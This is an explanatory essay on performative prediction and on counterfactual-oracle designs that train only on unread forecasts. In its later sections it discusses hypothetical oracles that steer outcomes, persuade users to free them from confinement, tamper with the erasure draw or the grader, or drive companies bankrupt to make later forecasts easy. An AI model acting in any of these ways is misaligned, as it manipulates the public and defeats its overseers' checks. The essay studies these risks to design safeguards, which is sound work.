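# When many independently trained predictors jointly shape the outcomes they forecast

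## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the probability of the thing it predicts. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but people who read an economic forecast or an election poll may act on it and so affect the result. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative public forecast of the economy would always invalidate itself, because people's responses to it would change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with that argument. Twenty years after Morgenstern, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy"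 for a false belief that makes itself true. He illustrated it with a fictional bank run, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts.

The standard example for AI is a share price. Suppose every investor trusts one AI forecaster, and it predicts that a certain share will fall by the close. Holders sell, the price drops, and the forecast comes true. Without the forecast, the price might have held. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions the opposite case, in which a predicted rise leads investors to bid the price up. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes forecasts and takes no other action. If enough people act on an oracle's answer, giving it has much the same effect as acting, even though the restriction makes oracles look like a cautious design. The paper's remedy is erasure, which means withholding the forecast from everyone on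 randomly chosen occasions and training the predictor only on those occasions.

Suppose several firms each build such a forecaster for the same market, and each applies erasure to its own. On a day when one firm withholds its forecast, the others still publish theirs and traders still act on them. Does the safeguard work then?

### What "independently trained" means

Two predictors are independently trained if they come from separate training runs and have separate owners who have not agreed on what to forecast or when to withhold a forecast. The owners can still buy the same data, copy the same published methods and even build on the same underlying model.

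Firms of this kind already exist. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described several start-ups whose AI forecasters bet on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. These forecasters are usually general models like ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. Two of the companies, FutureSearch and Preseen, put the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%. A human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%. The agreement could come from shared models, shared evidence, or a question with a fairly clear answer.

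A forecast moves a market only if traders take it seriously, and these systems are also accurate enough that people have reason to believe them. The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasting. The human benchmark dates from 2024, so the comparison relies on some extrapolation.

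### The feedback function and its fixed points

Write p for a published forecast, such as the probability that a share will fall today. The feedback function f gives the real probability of the fall once p is public. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this notation, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose the share has a 30% chance of falling on a day with no forecast, and every ten points of published probability add five points to the real one, because more holders sell. Then

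f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

An analyst who has studied only forecast-free days will publish 0.3. That raises the chance of a fall to 0.45, and a forecast that was right in private is wrong in public. Publishing 0.45 raises the chance again, to 0.525. The only forecast that survives its own publication is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Such a forecast is a fixed point, a value of p for which f(p) = p. (If f is continuous, at least one always exists.)

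The same arithmetic applies to quantities. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, publishing the oracle's forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. The fixed point for this company is 10.5, well above the 6 it would have earned without a forecast.

In practice a firm cannot see f, the rule that connects forecasts to outcomes. It has to learn from the forecasts it published and the outcomes that followed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) assumes that the forecaster is in this position.

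### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback is positive when a higher forecast raises the outcome, as with the share. Lending can work the same way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges a customer more interest because its model assigns them a high risk of default. The higher interest then makes default more likely.

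Feedback is negative when a higher forecast lowers the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be fastest, and so many drivers take it that it clogs. Conversely, a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers away and reduces the traffic. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of jamming without a forecast, and each ten-point increase in the forecast lowers that chance by five points. The chance of a jam given forecast p is then f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, and the fixed point is again 0.6.

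A mistaken forecast is easier to detect under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.7 in both examples, ten points above the fixed point. The share price then falls with probability 0.65, so the forecast is off by five points, while the road jams with probability 0.55, so the forecast is off by fifteen. Positive feedback moves the outcome towards the forecast and hides part of the error, so poor accuracy is less likely to expose a harmful forecast about share prices than one about traffic.

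Whether a forecast makes its outcome more or less likely depends on how readers respond, which isn't always obvious in advance. A poll that shows one candidate ahead may draw voters to that candidate or to the underdog. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prediction-market prices can likewise be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, because voters, donors and journalists organise their behaviour around them. The paper also questions whether accuracy is the right test for a market that influences behaviour in this way.

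### Scoring a forecast that has effects

Developers usually train predictors with a proper scoring rule. A forecaster gets its best expected score under such a rule by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. If q is the true belief and S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p, then S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p.

The quadratic score is a common example. It equals −(y − p)², where p is the reported probability that the share falls, and y is 1 if it falls and 0 if it does not, so a perfect score is zero. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it scores −0.09 if the share falls and −0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of −0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it scores −0.01 or −0.81, and its expected score drops to −0.25.

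That guarantee no longer holds once the report moves the outcome, and "the best forecast" can then mean two things. A forecast p is performatively stable if no alternative r scores better in the world that p produced, so that S(r, f(p)) > S(p, f(p)) for no r. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when its effect on the world counts too, so that p maximises S(p, f(p)). Under a proper scoring rule with a single best report, such as the quadratic score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data that such a forecast generates will contradict it.

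In the share example the two ideas lead to quite different forecasts.

| Published forecast p | Chance f(p) that the share then falls | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The stable forecast is 0.6, but the optimal one is 1.0, a forecast that the share is certain to fall. This is false, since the real chance of a fall is 80% if this forecast is announced. It is still optimal because an 80% event is easier to predict than a 60% event, and here the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

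### Two things called manipulation

A predictor that publishes 1.0 for this reason is steering, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) separates steering from ordinary learning by splitting the score into how well a new forecast fits the current world and how much the score changes because the new forecast changes the world. The stable forecast of 0.6 scores −0.24. In the world that forecast produced, a forecast of 1.0 would score −0.40, so a predictor that only learns has no reason to switch. But publishing 1.0 shifts the world, which adds 0.20 and brings the score to −0.20, so a predictor that counts this shift does better by switching.

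The share's chance of falling can also end up far from its undisturbed 30% without any steering. Suppose a forecaster is refitted every month to the previous month's record. It starts with a forecast of 0.3, and the share falls 45% of the time. The next forecast is therefore 0.45, the share falls 52.5% of the time, and the forecasts keep rising towards 0.6. The refitting never takes into account the effect of publishing the forecast. At 0.6 the forecast matches how often the share falls, which is twice as often as it would have fallen had no forecast been published.

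From the outside, this looks like excellent forecasting. When the forecaster publishes 60%, the share falls on 60% of those days, so an auditor who compares the two finds nothing wrong. Perdomo notes that, more generally, a predictor can shape outcomes so that they behave as if drawn from its own forecasts, and an observer could take it for merely "a great predictor". Perdomo also proves that this kind of accuracy is always achievable, however the forecasts affect outcomes, and that for yes-or-no outcomes it leads to stability. A good calibration record (events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time) is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't influence outcomes. The auditor would need to know what happens on days without forecasts.

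It is debatable whether this kind of self-confirmation counts as manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by whether they involve incentives, intent, covertness or harm. They say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they distinguish this from incidental influence. By that standard, steering can be intentional, but the monthly refit is not. They add that a system may lack the data or capacity to act on an incentive, which means that a reward for steering does not prove that a predictor steers.

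A manipulative equilibrium is a set of mutually consistent forecasts that holds the outcome away from where it would be without them. The definition doesn't require any predictor to intend this, or the effect to be harmful. The traffic forecast of 0.6 meets the definition by holding a road's chance of jamming at 60% instead of 90%, which drivers would presumably welcome. Forecasts that make a share fall twice as often also meet it, but they are harmful, at least to the people who own the share.

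In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes similarly distinguish "consequence-aware" oracles, which consider a prediction's effects when choosing it, from "consequence-blind" ones, which do not. They want oracles to be consequence-blind for safety, but concede that a blind oracle predicting the real world might still settle on a fixed point, and that nobody could say beforehand which one.

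The distinction matters more as the number of forecasters grows, because the two kinds of manipulation respond differently. Suppose five firms publish forecasts for the share, and their average replaces p in the feedback function. If all five publish 0.6, the share falls with probability 0.6, as with one forecaster. But each firm now controls only a fifth of the effect. If one firm tries to steer the outcome while the other four stay at 0.6, its best forecast is about 0.61, which improves its expected score by roughly one ten-thousandth. A lone forecaster trying to steer would forecast 1.0.

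This fits what Hardt and colleagues prove about digital platforms: a firm with little power to change people's behaviour can do little better than learn from the data it has, and competition reduces that power. Their model concerns firms competing for users, so it applies to forecasters of a shared market only by analogy, and a firm whose forecasts everyone follows would keep its incentive to steer however many rivals it had. Still, splitting the influence among many separate predictors weakens each one's incentive to steer. Their combined effect on the price stays as strong as before, so their forecasts can still confirm themselves without anyone intending it.

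## When a correct public forecast exists and when there are several

The forecasts for the share and the road could confirm themselves because each feedback function had a fixed point. Morgenstern's argument implied that the feedback function for an economic forecast might not have one. Each time the forecaster corrected the figure, people would react to the correction too.

Two papers answered this worry in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered market prices, while the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon considered election forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani separated private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them, and asked when a public forecast would still come true. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome has upper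 and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani inferred that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right.

### A curve that has to cross the diagonal

A published forecast p is correct when the resulting probability f(p) equals p. On a graph of f with both axes running from 0 to 1, this happens wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0, and it can't finish above it, because none is more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem applied to f(p) − p.

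A forecast with several numbers needs a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) A forecast for a three-candidate election consists of three vote shares that add up to 1, and the possible forecasts form a triangle. Each forecast leads voters to produce a result, which is also a point in the triangle, so if voters react continuously, at least one forecast comes true. If the set isn't convex, there may be no fixed point. For example, a quarter turn of a ring moves every point on it.

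The 1954 result concerns whether a correct public forecast exists, not whether repeated corrections will lead the forecaster to it. The philosopher Roger Buck read it as a claim about corrections, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called a tempting mistake. Suppose a road jams with probability f(p) = 1 − p when the public forecast is p. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 and never be right. But a forecaster who knew f could solve for the fixed point, 0.5, and be right on the first day.

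A correct forecast can exist without any forecaster ever finding it, because f is hard to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that knowing f includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the share example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the fixed point is 0.6. If holders react only half as strongly because they half trust the forecaster, the function becomes 0.3 + 0.25p and the fixed point drops to 0.4. If a forecaster overestimates that trust and publishes 0.6, the share will fall only 45% of the time.

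### Whole votes, thresholds and leaked news

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers. Suppose 101 people vote, and enough of them try to prove the forecast wrong that the first candidate gets 51 votes whenever the forecast is 50 or fewer, and 50 votes whenever it is 51 or more. No forecast is correct. The forecaster can get within one vote, but always names the wrong winner. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish a fact about society, even the fact that something is possible. He thought Simon's proof was redundant, since experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true.

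Simon returned to the question in 1997, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. The following year, the cosmologist John Barrow insisted in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices.

The essay *Fixed points and free will* gives a good reply for forecasts of probabilities. A choice between actions is discrete, but the probabilities of the actions vary continuously and form a convex set. A share's chance of falling, for example, can take any value from 0 to 1, even though the share either falls or doesn't. If someone reads a forecast of those probabilities and responds by choosing new ones, Brouwer's theorem applies again, provided the response is continuous. This reply doesn't help a pollster who has to name the winner of a very close election. It also doesn't answer Aubert's other point, because only observation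 can establish that people's responses are continuous.

Outcomes often don't change continuously with the forecast. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of graduating with help and 60% without, and counsellors help anyone with a forecast below 70%. A forecast of 60% brings help, which raises the chance to 80%, but a forecast of 80% brings no help and leaves it at 60%. No single forecast is correct, because the curve of outcomes against forecasts jumps at the cutoff and never meets the diagonal, where the two are equal. Automatic trading rules that sell a share above a set probability would put a similar jump in its curve.

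*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continues Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Its main result is that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

More data can make a correct public forecast impossible, as in this invented example. Each morning a forecaster receives a confidential report on a company, and good and bad reports are equally common. If traders don't know which kind has arrived, the share price falls on 40% of good mornings and 60% of bad ones. If they do know, the opening price already reflects the news, and the share price falls half the time either way. If the forecaster publishes 40% on good mornings and 60% on bad ones, traders can infer the report, so the true figure becomes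 50% on both. If the forecaster publishes 50% every morning, traders can't infer the report, and the forecaster knows that the true figure is 40% or 60%, depending on the report. No other numbers would be correct either, because traders can infer the report whenever the forecast varies with it, which makes the true figure 50% every morning. A second forecaster who never sees the report can publish 50% every morning and be correct given the data available to that forecaster.

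### Accurate forecasts without continuity

The 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no practical method for finding it when f is unknown. Perdomo gives such a method, which works even when the public's response is discontinuous, but its forecasts are correct only in a weaker sense.

Let x stand for what the forecaster knows about a case, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p) that assigns a weight to each case. For example, it might count only students from one school whose forecasts were near 70%. Perdomo counts a forecaster as accurate if its weighted errors nearly cancel for every test in a chosen collection:

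|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

With a single test that weights all cases equally, the condition requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome, but it becomes stricter with a richer collection of tests.

The proof starts from a harder problem, a game in which the forecaster commits to a forecasting rule each round and an opponent who can see the forecast then picks the outcome. Existing algorithms for this game keep the total weighted error growing more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. They therefore also work when the public reacts to forecasts in some fixed way, which is a much easier problem. Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds, publishing its forecasts and saving the rule it used in each round, and then draws one of the saved rules at random for every new case. Apart from a term that depends on the algorithm, the error shrinks in proportion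 to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. That is about as fast as ordinary learning from a population that ignores forecasts.

K29, one of these algorithms, adds up past errors for each candidate forecast, giving more weight to errors on similar cases and similar forecasts. If forecasts near 0.4 have been too low and forecasts near 0.6 too high, it searches between them for a value at which the weighted sum is zero. Such a value exists because the sum changes continuously with the forecast, just as Simon's curve crosses the diagonal because it is continuous. But here the continuity comes from the algorithm's measure of similarity, which the forecaster chooses, so the method works even if the public reacts abruptly.

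At the school, such a forecaster could switch at random between 70% and 69.9%. Half the students would get help and graduate 80% of the time, and the other half would graduate 60% of the time. An auditor who pooled all the forecasts of about 70% would find that about 70% of the students graduated, but one who checked the two forecasts separately would find each off by about ten percentage points. Perdomo's guarantee still holds because it covers tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests can't distinguish 69.9% from 70% if the two are close enough. The proof also assumes that the outcome depends only on the case and the published number, so it doesn't cover the trader who knows the forecaster's whole rule and can infer from "40%" that the report was good.

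Accuracy in this sense doesn't make a forecast useful. Perdomo constructs a world in which the event's probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster that switches between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test, yet the event still happens about half the time and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. The expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this world. Publishing 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes, which the builder of a safe oracle wants to avoid.

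### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

A continuous curve must meet the diagonal at least once and may meet it several times. Under negative feedback it meets the diagonal only once, because f(p) − p decreases throughout. Weak positive feedback also gives a single fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees exactly one fixed point when a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than some fixed fraction of that change. The share meets this condition because raising the forecast by ten points raises the outcome by only five. Several fixed points can exist only if there is a stretch where raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by at least one point.

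Palacio-Vera traces the difference to how people respond to one another. "Hermits", such as drivers choosing a route, do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while "trackers", such as bank depositors, do the same. In Palacio-Vera's model, a population of trackers makes any forecast come true if they fully believe it, which amounts to a curve that lies along the diagonal. If a significant share of people are hermits, and people partly correct their expectations after each mistake, behaviour settles at a single equilibrium.

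Oesterheld and colleagues give an example between these extremes. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes probability p, the real probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper publishes 0.1, depositors stay calm and a run follows 10% of the time. If it publishes 0.9, they panic and a run follows 90% of the time. All three forecasts are correct in the full 1954 sense, and each would pass a calibration check. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 also have the same expected quadratic score, −0.09, though the bank is fairly safe under the first and will probably collapse under the second.

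They differ in what happens after a small error, which depends on the slope of f at the fixed point.

| Correct forecast | Slope of f there | Forecast published five points too high | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.65 | 0.660 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.928 |

Near 0.1 and 0.9 the slope is below 1, so the outcome is closer to the fixed point than the forecast was. A newspaper that revised its forecast to match the outcome would move back towards the fixed point. Near 0.6 the slope is above 1, so the outcome is further away than the forecast was, and each revision would widen the gap. The forecast of 0.6 is correct, but a forecaster who learns from results is unlikely to stay there, because revisions starting below 0.6 lead down to calm and those starting above it lead up to panic.

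The newspaper would also have trouble telling from the results that its forecast was between fixed points. For forecasts from 0.1 to 0.9, the real probability is always within 5.4 percentage points of the published one. The gap is widest at a forecast of 0.3, where the real probability is 24.6%. An auditor would need nearly 300 comparable cases for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors, and bank runs are too rare to provide that many.

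Whether any of the three is a manipulative equilibrium depends on how often depositors would run if the newspaper published nothing, and f doesn't give that number.

### Joint fixed points for several predictors

Now let n firms publish forecasts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each for its own event. Together the forecasts are a point in an n-dimensional cube (a square for two firms), which is closed, bounded and convex. Once the public has reacted, each event has an actual probability, and the list of these probabilities is another point in the same cube. If these probabilities vary continuously with the forecasts, Brouwer's theorem applies as before and there is at least one joint fixed point, a set of forecasts that are all correct once all of them are public.

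Suppose five firms forecast a run on the same bank and depositors respond to the average forecast, which replaces p in f. The bank has only one real probability of a run, so if every firm is correct, they have all published that number and the average equals it. The only joint fixed points are therefore those where all five firms publish 0.1, all publish 0.6 or all publish 0.9. A split can't be an equilibrium. If four firms publish 0.1 and the fifth publishes 0.9, for example, the average is 0.26 and the real chance of a run is about 21%, so the four are too low by 11 points and the fifth is too high by 69.

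Adding firms leaves the set of possible equilibria unchanged but reduces the effect of any one firm's error. When all five forecast 0.6, a five-point mistake by one of them moves the average by one point and the chance of a run by about 1.2 points. If all five make the same mistake, the chance moves by six points, as it did with the newspaper alone. Whether the group then drifts towards calm or panic depends on which side of 0.6 the average falls, which no single firm controls.

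Each of the five firms could stay accurate over time, by the tests it had chosen, without understanding any of this or knowing that the others existed. The algorithms that Perdomo uses stay accurate by such tests even if an opponent picks the outcomes freely, and a firm's rivals count as part of that opponent.

The analysis is less simple when firms forecast different events. Suppose savers move their money to whichever of two banks looks safer, so that a low forecast for one bank raises the chance of a run on the other. The first firm publishes p₁ for the first bank, and the second publishes p₂ for the second. Let the chance of a run be f(1 − p₂) at the first bank and f(1 − p₁) at the second, where f is the newspaper's function. Neither firm's forecast directly affects the bank it covers. If the second firm's forecast never changed, the first firm's forecast would have no effect on the event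 it predicts.

Together, though, the two have several fixed points. If the first firm publishes 0.9 and the second 0.1, both are correct, because f(0.9) = 0.9 and f(0.1) = 0.1. If they swap numbers, both are correct again, but the other bank is in danger. In a third correct pair, both forecasts are near 0.49. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct pair, but which bank faces the likely run depends on where the two firms start and how they learn.

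## How withholding forecasts in training protects one predictor

A forecaster that learns from the results of its own published forecasts can settle on a number it has helped to bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from forecasts that nobody read. They had in mind an oracle of unlimited intelligence that could use its answers to persuade its users to release it from confinement. They reasoned that a design that withstands this danger should also be safe with weaker systems. The design applies equally to a forecaster whose answers only move share prices.

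### The draw, the grader and the reward

A user asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random draw then determines whether anyone will read the answer.

Usually someone will. In that case the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the users see the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure, the event E, and no human ever sees the answer. An automatic grader stores it, waits for the true value of F to appear in a source chosen beforehand, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o). S is a proper scoring rule, which for a quantity like profit means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. If I_E is 1 when E happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

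R = I_E · S(F, o).

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls the two cases "read mode" and "reward mode" and explains them with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. In read mode the reward is always zero, so no arrow runs to it. In reward mode nobody reads the answer, so no arrow runs from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time.

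### Why the best answer is the undisturbed one

Write 𝔼 for an expected value, to keep it apart from the erasure E. The expected reward for an answer o is

𝔼[R | o] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The draw is random and the answer can't affect it, so P(E) is a constant and makes no difference to which answer is best. When E happens nobody reads o, so F has the same expected value whatever the answer was: 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E). The oracle is left with an ordinary forecasting problem in which the target doesn't move, and under a proper scoring rule its best answer is

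o = 𝔼(F | E).

The quadratic score shows what has happened to the incentive to steer. On erased occasions its expected value splits into two parts:

𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼(F | E) − o)².

The first part depends on how unpredictable F is. A steering predictor raises its score by making the outcome more predictable, which is why a forecast of 1.0 was optimal in the share example. Here the answer o appears only in the second part, so the predictor can't raise its score this way. On days when nobody reads a forecast, the share falls with probability 0.3, so an answer of 0.3 has an expected score of −0.21 and an answer of 1.0 has −0.70.

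The derivation fails if the answer can affect the draw. The quadratic score is never above zero and a published answer earns zero, so an oracle that could tamper with the draw would score best by ensuring its answers were never graded.

𝔼(F | E) is also not quite the outcome in a world without oracles. Traders who expect a forecast every morning may react to its absence, and the opening price may still reflect the previous day's forecast. Users may also take the same question to a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. All of these change what the oracle is predicting, but none gives its erased answer any influence.

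The design limits what users can ask, since the grader needs a true value to compare with the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the first company earned a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, the feedback rule described earlier changed a profit of b to 0.7b + 0.6p. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erased episodes.

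For the company with b = 6, three forecasts are worth comparing.

| Forecast p | How a forecaster would arrive at it | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Training on erased episodes only | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | Refitting once to the published result | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | Refitting until the forecast confirms itself | 10.5 |

Erasure stops the climb from 6 to 10.5 at the first step, because the profit of 7.8 never enters the training data. This protects a lone forecaster against both kinds of manipulation. It gains nothing by steering outcomes, and the outcomes it has changed can't influence its next forecast. Publishing the forecast of 6 still raises the profit by 1.8, but the effect doesn't compound.

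Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted two error curves against the number of erased episodes. The squared error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on published forecasts, because the network had learned what each company would earn if nobody read the forecast. Once the network has learned this perfectly, a company earns 1.3 times its forecast when the forecast is published. If users ask about all 26 companies equally often, the average squared error is about 19, and further training can't reduce it.

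The simulation confirms that a network trained on erased data learns the undisturbed values. It is weaker evidence about steering. A network this simple, fitted to recorded profits, couldn't have learned that its forecasts affected them, so the argument against steering depends on the derivation.

### Choosing the training days at random

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the same method for supervising machines. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system that trades assets or operates machinery tosses a heavily biased coin before it acts. It consults a human if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of perhaps 0.001%. In every case, it acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. Since the system can't predict the toss, it only needs to predict what the human will say if the coin lands heads.

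Christiano wanted the coin to come up heads occasionally in practice, because real consultations keep the overseer alert and supply training data. A sophisticated predictor could work with very few consultations by drawing on related information, but a weak one might need them regularly.

This trade-off is awkward for a market forecaster. A year has about 250 trading days, so a firm that withholds 1% of its daily forecasts gets two or three training days a year. If it withholds 20%, it gets fifty, but its customers go without a forecast one day in five. It helps that Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one erasure to cover many questions, with the scores added together. But share prices tend to fall on the same days, so the predictor learns less from a hundred shares on one erased day than it would from a hundred separate days.

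The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) always gives users their answer, because erasures happen only inside the model of the world that it uses for planning. This means there are no real days on which the answer went unread, so the model's predictions about such days can't be checked. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines the risks of using language models as predictors, gives a reason to want such a check. If users ask a model to assume something very improbable, it may predict a strange world in which the assumption makes sense. For a famous forecaster, "nobody read this" could be such an assumption, unless its forecasts regularly go unread.

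Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated the design into the terms of ordinary machine learning. An "erasure" then simply means that the current episode has become a training example. Wei Dai's version has three requirements:

- **Independent labels.** Training is supervised, so the predictor learns by comparing its answers with recorded outcomes, or labels. Its answer stays in protected storage until the label exists and so can't influence it. People may still look at the question.
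- **Continual learning.** The predictor never stops training, so it can adapt when the world changes, though it may perform badly in the meantime.
- **Random selection.** The choice of training episodes is random, and comes after the predictor has answered.

Wei Dai took the last requirement from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the learner can't predict which cases will be used for training, those cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour in training should carry over to the other cases. A forecaster should therefore forecast the same way outside training, but its forecasts may be less accurate there. The network forecasts 6 whether or not people will read the forecast, but the company earns 6 if they don't read it and 7.8 if they do.

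In much supervised learning, the labels are independent of the system's predictions because developers collect the data before the system exists. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a system keeps predicting as if it had no influence even after deployment, when it may have a lot. Labels are no longer independent once the predictions can affect them, as when an online predictor of share prices learns from prices that its own forecasts have moved. A firm that wants to keep learning from live data needs erasure, or something like it, to keep its labels independent.

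### Objections about the grader and the trained model

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected to Wei Dai's post on the grounds that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so its score isn't causally independent of what the oracle does. Turner argued that making the grader hard to hack leaves you running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you. Wei Dai replied that a grader which only stores a number and computes a distance seems much harder to exploit than one that uses labels people produce after seeing the oracle's answer.

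Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual way to adjust a network to reduce its error, would not optimise for hacking the grader. A model that gave itself a perfect score would stop changing, but so would a model that sabotaged its training in any other way. Christiano therefore classed the worry as an inner alignment problem, which concerns whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on.

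Wei Dai agreed but then found the problem harder than it had looked. A model that tries to minimize its forecasting error behaves the same as one that tries to minimize the grader's recorded number in every episode without tampering. No one could tell them apart by their scores, so someone would have to examine how they work inside. Even the first model could reduce its error by changing the outcome, if it found a way out of its confinement. The designer needs a model that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which Wei Dai called a "rather unnatural kind of agent".

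Another worry is that the derivation assumes the oracle optimizes each answer only for the current score. A predictor that also optimized for later scores might publish alarming forecasts until a company went bankrupt, because its share price would then be easy to predict on every erased day. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions the general possibility that a model might manipulate the world to get easier questions later.

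Whether training would produce such a predictor depends on the method. A commenter named Ofer imagined a procedure that scrambles a network after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. The networks that survived would be those whose behaviour made their future tasks succeed. Ofer later accepted that this reasoning doesn't apply to gradient descent. Wei Dai argued that each update reduces the error on the current episode, and so pushes against sacrificing that episode for later ones. Random selection strengthens this argument, because the oracle can't predict whether today's alarming forecast will reach the public, and if the day is erased, the forecast scores badly.

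AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger still thought it quite plausible that far-sighted models would emerge, perhaps because they are simpler or easier for training to find. In a separate exchange, Christiano told Wei Dai that most algorithms in use are known to optimise each episode separately, at least roughly. Christiano's point is about what training rewards, so it doesn't settle Hubinger's concern about what a model might come to pursue without being rewarded for it. Wei Dai wrote that it was "wrong or misleading" to describe the counterfactual oracle as safe without qualification. Erasure removes one specific reward for manipulation, but a predictor could still have other reasons to manipulate.

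### A forecast for a world without readers

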